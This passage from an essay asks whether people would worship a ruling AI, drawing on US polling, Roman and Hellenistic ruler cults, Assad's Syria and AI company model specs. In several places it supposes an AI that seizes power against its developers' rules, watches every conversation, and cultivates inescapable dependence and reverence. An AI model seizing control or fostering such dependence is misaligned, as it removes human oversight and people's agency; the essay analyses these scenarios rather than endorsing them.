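Uyar offers no data on whether people would hand over authority to AI. In a June 2025 Pew survey, 60% of Americans wanted AI to have no role in deciding how to govern the country, while 27% accepted some role, including 4% who wanted a big one (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Even for choosing juries, 47% wanted AI to have no role and 33% accepted one.

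Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports the newest figures, from a survey of 5,154 American adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human review, on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. For each of these decisions, 45% to 54% thought AI should not be used at all. More would let AI assist (34% for hiring and 26% for parole).

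The Rutgers researchers had asked similar questions in late 2024, so their data offer a small test of Uyar's loop. Over those two years AI became much more capable, and the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%. Confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46%, though it should have risen if use and success produced trust. Among people who used AI daily, 48% said they were worried about it. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that people can use a tool without fully trusting it.

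Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46%, but the parties switched places. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had this confidence. By August 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%. AI did not become better for Republicans and worse for Democrats in that time, so the most likely explanation is that a Republican president who promotes AI took office. People may judge an AI partly by whose side it seems to be on. If they judged a ruling AI the same way, its early admirers would come disproportionately from whichever group it seemed to favour.

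One Rutgers result suggests that the public would be bad at noticing an AI's mistakes. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works. But when judging whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right on average, about the same as guessing. The whole sample averaged 48%.

Pew's percentages are more reliable than the Rutgers team's, because Pew draws its panel from random addresses, while the Rutgers team recruited people online with quotas and then weighted the answers. But both surveys point the same way. Opinion outside the United States may be friendlier. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans and 75% of people in China supported giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Supporters may be expressing contempt for politicians more than faith in software.

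All these answers concern AI systems that have never governed anyone, and people might feel differently about one that had ended a war. An AI could also come to rule without majority support, if officials delegated one decision after another to it or if it took control. The polls therefore suggest that many Americans would resent a ruling AI at first. They cannot be used to predict the following twenty years, and people have often got used to rulers they did not want.

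### The Roman emperor in Asia Minor

History offers better evidence of how people treat a power they cannot resist once it has arrived. In *Rituals and Power*, Price studied why Greek cities in Asia Minor, now part of Turkey, treated the Roman emperor as a god. The cities were used to thinking of themselves as self-governing, but they were now subject to a man most of their inhabitants would never see. They had no political concept that suited him, but they believed in gods who were distant, immensely strong and open to requests. So they gave him temples, sacrifices and festivals like those of their gods. Price writes, in a passage quoted in Harland's *Imperial Cults within local cultural life*, that they "represented the emperor to themselves in the familiar terms of divine power".

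Rome seldom had to demand that people worship the emperor. Cities asked permission to build temples to him and competed for the honour, and their leading families gained prestige by serving as priests. This is the best historical support for expecting people to worship a ruling AI. Like the emperor, the AI would be a power unlike any earlier government, and people would probably understand it through the closest ideas they already had.

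Greeks could treat a powerful ruler as one more god to worship alongside the others. Many scholars have seen this as a departure from real religion, but the historian Stefano Caneva argues that worshipping political leaders was a normal part of Greek polytheism. Christians and Jews in the same cities could not add the emperor to their worship, and Christians and Jews today would have the same difficulty with an AI. People with no religion might instead see the AI as a very competent civil service.

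Scholars have long disagreed about whether people who worshipped Roman emperors were sincere. The Swedish historian Martin Nilsson thought the cult "lacked all genuine religious content" and served to show loyalty and satisfy ambitious families. Harland replies with evidence from clubs that met for their own purposes. At Pergamon, an association of hymn-singers was still celebrating Augustus's birthday more than a century after his death. Its members also held secret rites lasting several days, with incense, special cakes and lamps, and probably revealed an image of Augustus by lamplight. At Ephesus, worshippers of the goddess Demeter included the emperors in their yearly mysteries.

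People who spent their own evenings and money this way are better evidence of sincerity than a crowd at an official festival, but they had other motives too. Harland thinks the Demeter-worshippers who wrote to the Roman governor about their rites were seeking the prestige of his recognition. Individuals also left written petitions at the feet of the emperor's statues, which looks like prayer but was also a sensible way to bring a legal complaint to his officials.

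Price set aside what individuals felt, because he thought rituals were a shared way of understanding the world and that asking about private emotion imposed a modern, Christian idea of religion. Harland largely agrees. This is a good way to study Roman Asia Minor, but it only half answers the question about a ruling AI. People there did worship a ruler, mostly without being forced to, and placed him among the gods in their picture of the world. We cannot learn from the inscriptions how many of them felt awe.

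### A king the Athenians could see

An earlier Greek case shows that visible power and direct contact can lead people to worship a ruler. When the Macedonian king Demetrius visited Athens in 291 or 290 BCE, the Athenians welcomed him with incense, dancing and a hymn. Nelson translates the surviving text in *Attic Tradition and Tragic Allusion in the Ithyphallic Hymn for Demetrius Poliorcetes*. The Athenians sang that other gods were far away, or deaf, or did not exist, or ignored them. They told Demetrius, "But you we see present here, not made of wood nor stone, but real." They criticized their own gods much as Psalm 115 criticizes idols, and concluded that they should pray to Demetrius.

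The hymn goes on to ask Demetrius, in return, to make peace and to punish the Aetolians, a rival Greek power whose raids harmed Athenian interests. He attacked the Aetolians in 289. Historians still disagree about how much the Athenians believed what they sang, and Nelson also finds hints of resistance in the hymn. One ancient critic complained that Athenians sang it even at home, which would suggest enthusiasm, but he was trying to show how low they had sunk. Demetrius himself was reportedly displeased by the flattery.

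Athens first gave Demetrius divine honours in 307 BCE, after he freed the city from another ruler. When he lost a great battle in 301, the Athenians refused to let him back in. A few years after singing the hymn, they revolted against him. Their worship rose and fell with his power and usefulness, much as one would expect if it was mostly a bargain. An AI with decisive power would not lose a battle, so its subjects' devotion might never be tested in this way.

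### Acting as if in Assad's Syria

Hafez al-Assad ruled Syria from 1970 to 2000, and his portrait was everywhere. Official speeches called him the "father", the "gallant knight" and the nation's "premier pharmacist". According to Wedeen's *Ambiguities of Domination*, most Syrians did not believe these claims, including the people who wrote them. She asks why a government short of money would spend so much on them.

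Wedeen (2000) argues in *Ambiguities after Asad* that Asad's cult was meant to produce obedience, which does not require belief. Citizens behaved "as if" they revered him. They signed oaths in blood, hung his picture in shop windows and held up placards that together formed his face. Each person saw everyone else complying and concluded that resistance was hopeless. The cult's absurdity helped, because making people repeat obvious nonsense showed how much power he had over them. The regime relied less on prison and torture in the 1990s, when the cult was at full strength, although the threat remained.

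Syrians also told jokes about the cult, and laughing together showed them that other people did not believe in it either. Wedeen thinks this made them feel less alone but did not free them, since they went on complying. If a ruling AI could hear every conversation, people who feared it might not risk such jokes, and each might suppose that everyone else was devout.

Wedeen says some Syrians, particularly in groups such as students, teachers and salaried professionals, were genuinely loyal to the regime, as distinct from the cult, in return for goods and services. A ruling AI that kept everyone fed and healthy would probably receive far more of this loyalty, but it would be closer to what people feel toward a good employer than to religious awe, and it could end when the benefits did. After rebels overthrew Assad's son Bashar in December 2024, crowds pulled down the father's statues. Thirteen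 years of civil war had given them new reasons to hate the family, so this is only rough evidence of what Syrians had felt in the 1990s.

### Why full temples would prove little

Syrians did what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, which means hiding one's real view and expressing a different one because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he suggests that people weigh three things before they speak: whether their words will change anything, how others will reward or punish them, and how much it hurts to lie. Under a ruling AI, one person's words would change nothing, and the AI could control that person's home and medicine, so only the discomfort of lying would weigh against joining in.

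Outward worship under a ruler is weak evidence of reverence. Suppose that 10% of people sincerely revere an AI and that all of them attend its ceremonies. If the AI doesn't reward attendance and only 5% of everyone else comes, then 10 of every 14.5 people present are sincere, or about 69%. If the AI rewards attendance and 95% of everyone else comes, only 10 of every 95.5 are sincere, or about 10%. An observer would then learn almost nothing about whether someone is sincere by seeing them at a ceremony.

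Kuran's theory also explains how a society that looks devout can change overnight. In a group of ten people who all attend worship, each might be willing to stop once a certain number of others have stopped. If those numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, the person with 0 stops but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. If one of the people waiting for two becomes slightly braver and waits for only one, that person stops too. Then the other person with 2 stops, then the person with 3, and so on until nine of the ten have left, although hardly anyone's feelings have changed. Something like this happened in Eastern Europe in 1989. But those governments could be overthrown, and people living under an AI that could not be overthrown would have less reason to hope that stopping would achieve anything.

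Researchers can estimate a ruler's real support with a list experiment. They ask each person in one group how many of three named people they support, but not which ones. They ask a second group the same question with the ruler's name added to the list. If the averages are 1.2 and 1.9, about 70% support the ruler, though no individual has said so. The political scientist Timothy Frye and colleagues did this in Russia in 2015 and estimated that about 80% supported Vladimir Putin, only slightly fewer than said so when asked directly. So public support under an authoritarian ruler can be mostly real. But a list experiment works only if people believe that nobody can identify their answers. Few would believe this under an AI that read everything they wrote, so the AI might be the only one who knew how many people revered it.

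Pretence may become sincere over time, as devotion that begins as insurance may. Kuran argues that when nobody dares to criticise something in public, people gradually stop hearing the arguments against it, and the next generation may never think of them. The hymn-singers of Pergamon, who honoured an emperor who had died before their grandparents were born, may never have thought of any arguments against worshipping him. But Soviet citizens lived with the cult of Lenin for seventy years, and many of those who grew up with it seem to have found it boring.

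### Whether the AI wants to be worshipped

Much would depend on how the AI behaved. It could cultivate worship, as Assad did. It could permit worship without asking for it, as most Roman emperors did in the eastern provinces. It could also refuse worship, though refusal does not always prevent it. In 41 CE the emperor Claudius wrote to the people of Alexandria declining a priest and temples of his own, but the Roman governor of Egypt published the letter with an introduction inviting them to admire the greatness of "our god Caesar".

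A ruling AI would be better able than Claudius to get people to accept its refusal of worship. It could explain itself to each person separately, point out its own mistakes, and decline to favor worshippers. That would remove the motive to feign reverence, so any remaining devotion would more probably be sincere, though some believers would take the AI's modesty as further proof of its greatness.

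AI companies today want their models to discourage unhealthy dependence. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI uses the term "emotional reliance" for signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace support from other people or disrupt daily life, and that it tests whether ChatGPT's answers reinforce this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, also calls for them to support people's ties to the wider world. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised this document around five values, including human agency, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

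OpenAI also tries to keep its models from acquiring a mission. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, which it does not want models to pursue autonomously. Models should instead follow instructions within the limits the company sets. An AI that had really absorbed this would have no reason of its own to take charge of the world for everyone's good. People could still instruct it to govern, though, and then following their intent would be in tension with the value of human agency.

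Anthropic relies more on its model's own judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes acceptable reliance as the kind a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code may be happy never to learn programming, but a lonely person might not want to depend on Claude for company. Anthropic also wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether the AI deserves it, and wants Claude to be willing to refuse power it should not have. It applies the document to its general-access Claude models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

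Critics think Claude's constitution may itself encourage undue trust. Writers for Lawfare object that it invites readers to think of Claude as having a good person's moral character, and that calling it a constitution lends a company's product the authority of public law. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar asks what happens when the loyalty Anthropic expects from Claude conflicts with the aim of building an environment in which people can trust what AI tells them.

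These rules are useful evidence about what chatbots will do for the next few years, but weaker evidence about what a ruling AI would do. An AI that had seized power would already have broken its developers' rules, so nobody could count on it to keep the ones about dependence. If governments handed over power lawfully, the rules might survive, but they would be hard to apply. People who depended on an AI for everything might well endorse that dependence on reflection, because the AI would have supplied most of their information for years.

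### Conditions that might produce reverence

The cases suggest five conditions that could make people more likely to worship a power. The table shows which conditions each case meets and what is known about whether the worship was sincere. "AI churches" refers to Way of the Future, Theta Noir and Robotheism, which have few confirmed members.

| Condition | AI churches | People devoted to chatbots | Roman emperor in Asia Minor | Demetrius in Athens | Assad's Syria | A ruling AI |
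|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible power | Not met | Barely met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Benefits credited to it | Promised only | Met, mainly comfort and insight | Met | Met | Partly met | Likely at first |
| Direct contact | Mostly not met | Met, often daily | Not met for most people | Met during his visits | Not met for most people | Up to the AI |
| Social reinforcement | Weak | Partly met, in online groups | Met | Met | Met | Up to the AI and its subjects |
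| No exit | Not met | Not met | Met | Partly met, since the city revolted | Met | Met |
| Signs of sincere reverence | Few | Clear in some cases | Disputed | Disputed | Few, though some loyalty was real | Unknown |

Syria meets the conditions concerned with force (visible power, social pressure and no exit), and it produced a great deal of worship but very little reverence. People devoted to chatbots meet hardly any of those conditions, but they talk to their god every day and feel that it has helped them, and some are plainly sincere. The five cases were chosen for their interest and are not a fair sample, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that power and the lack of an exit get people to take part in worship, while personal contact and felt benefits do more to make them sincere.

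On that reading, an AI that governed through distant decrees would probably get obedience and some empty ritual. An AI that had cured someone's child, spoke kindly to them every evening and never let them escape it would be more likely to win their reverence than any of these rulers, because none of them met all five conditions at once.
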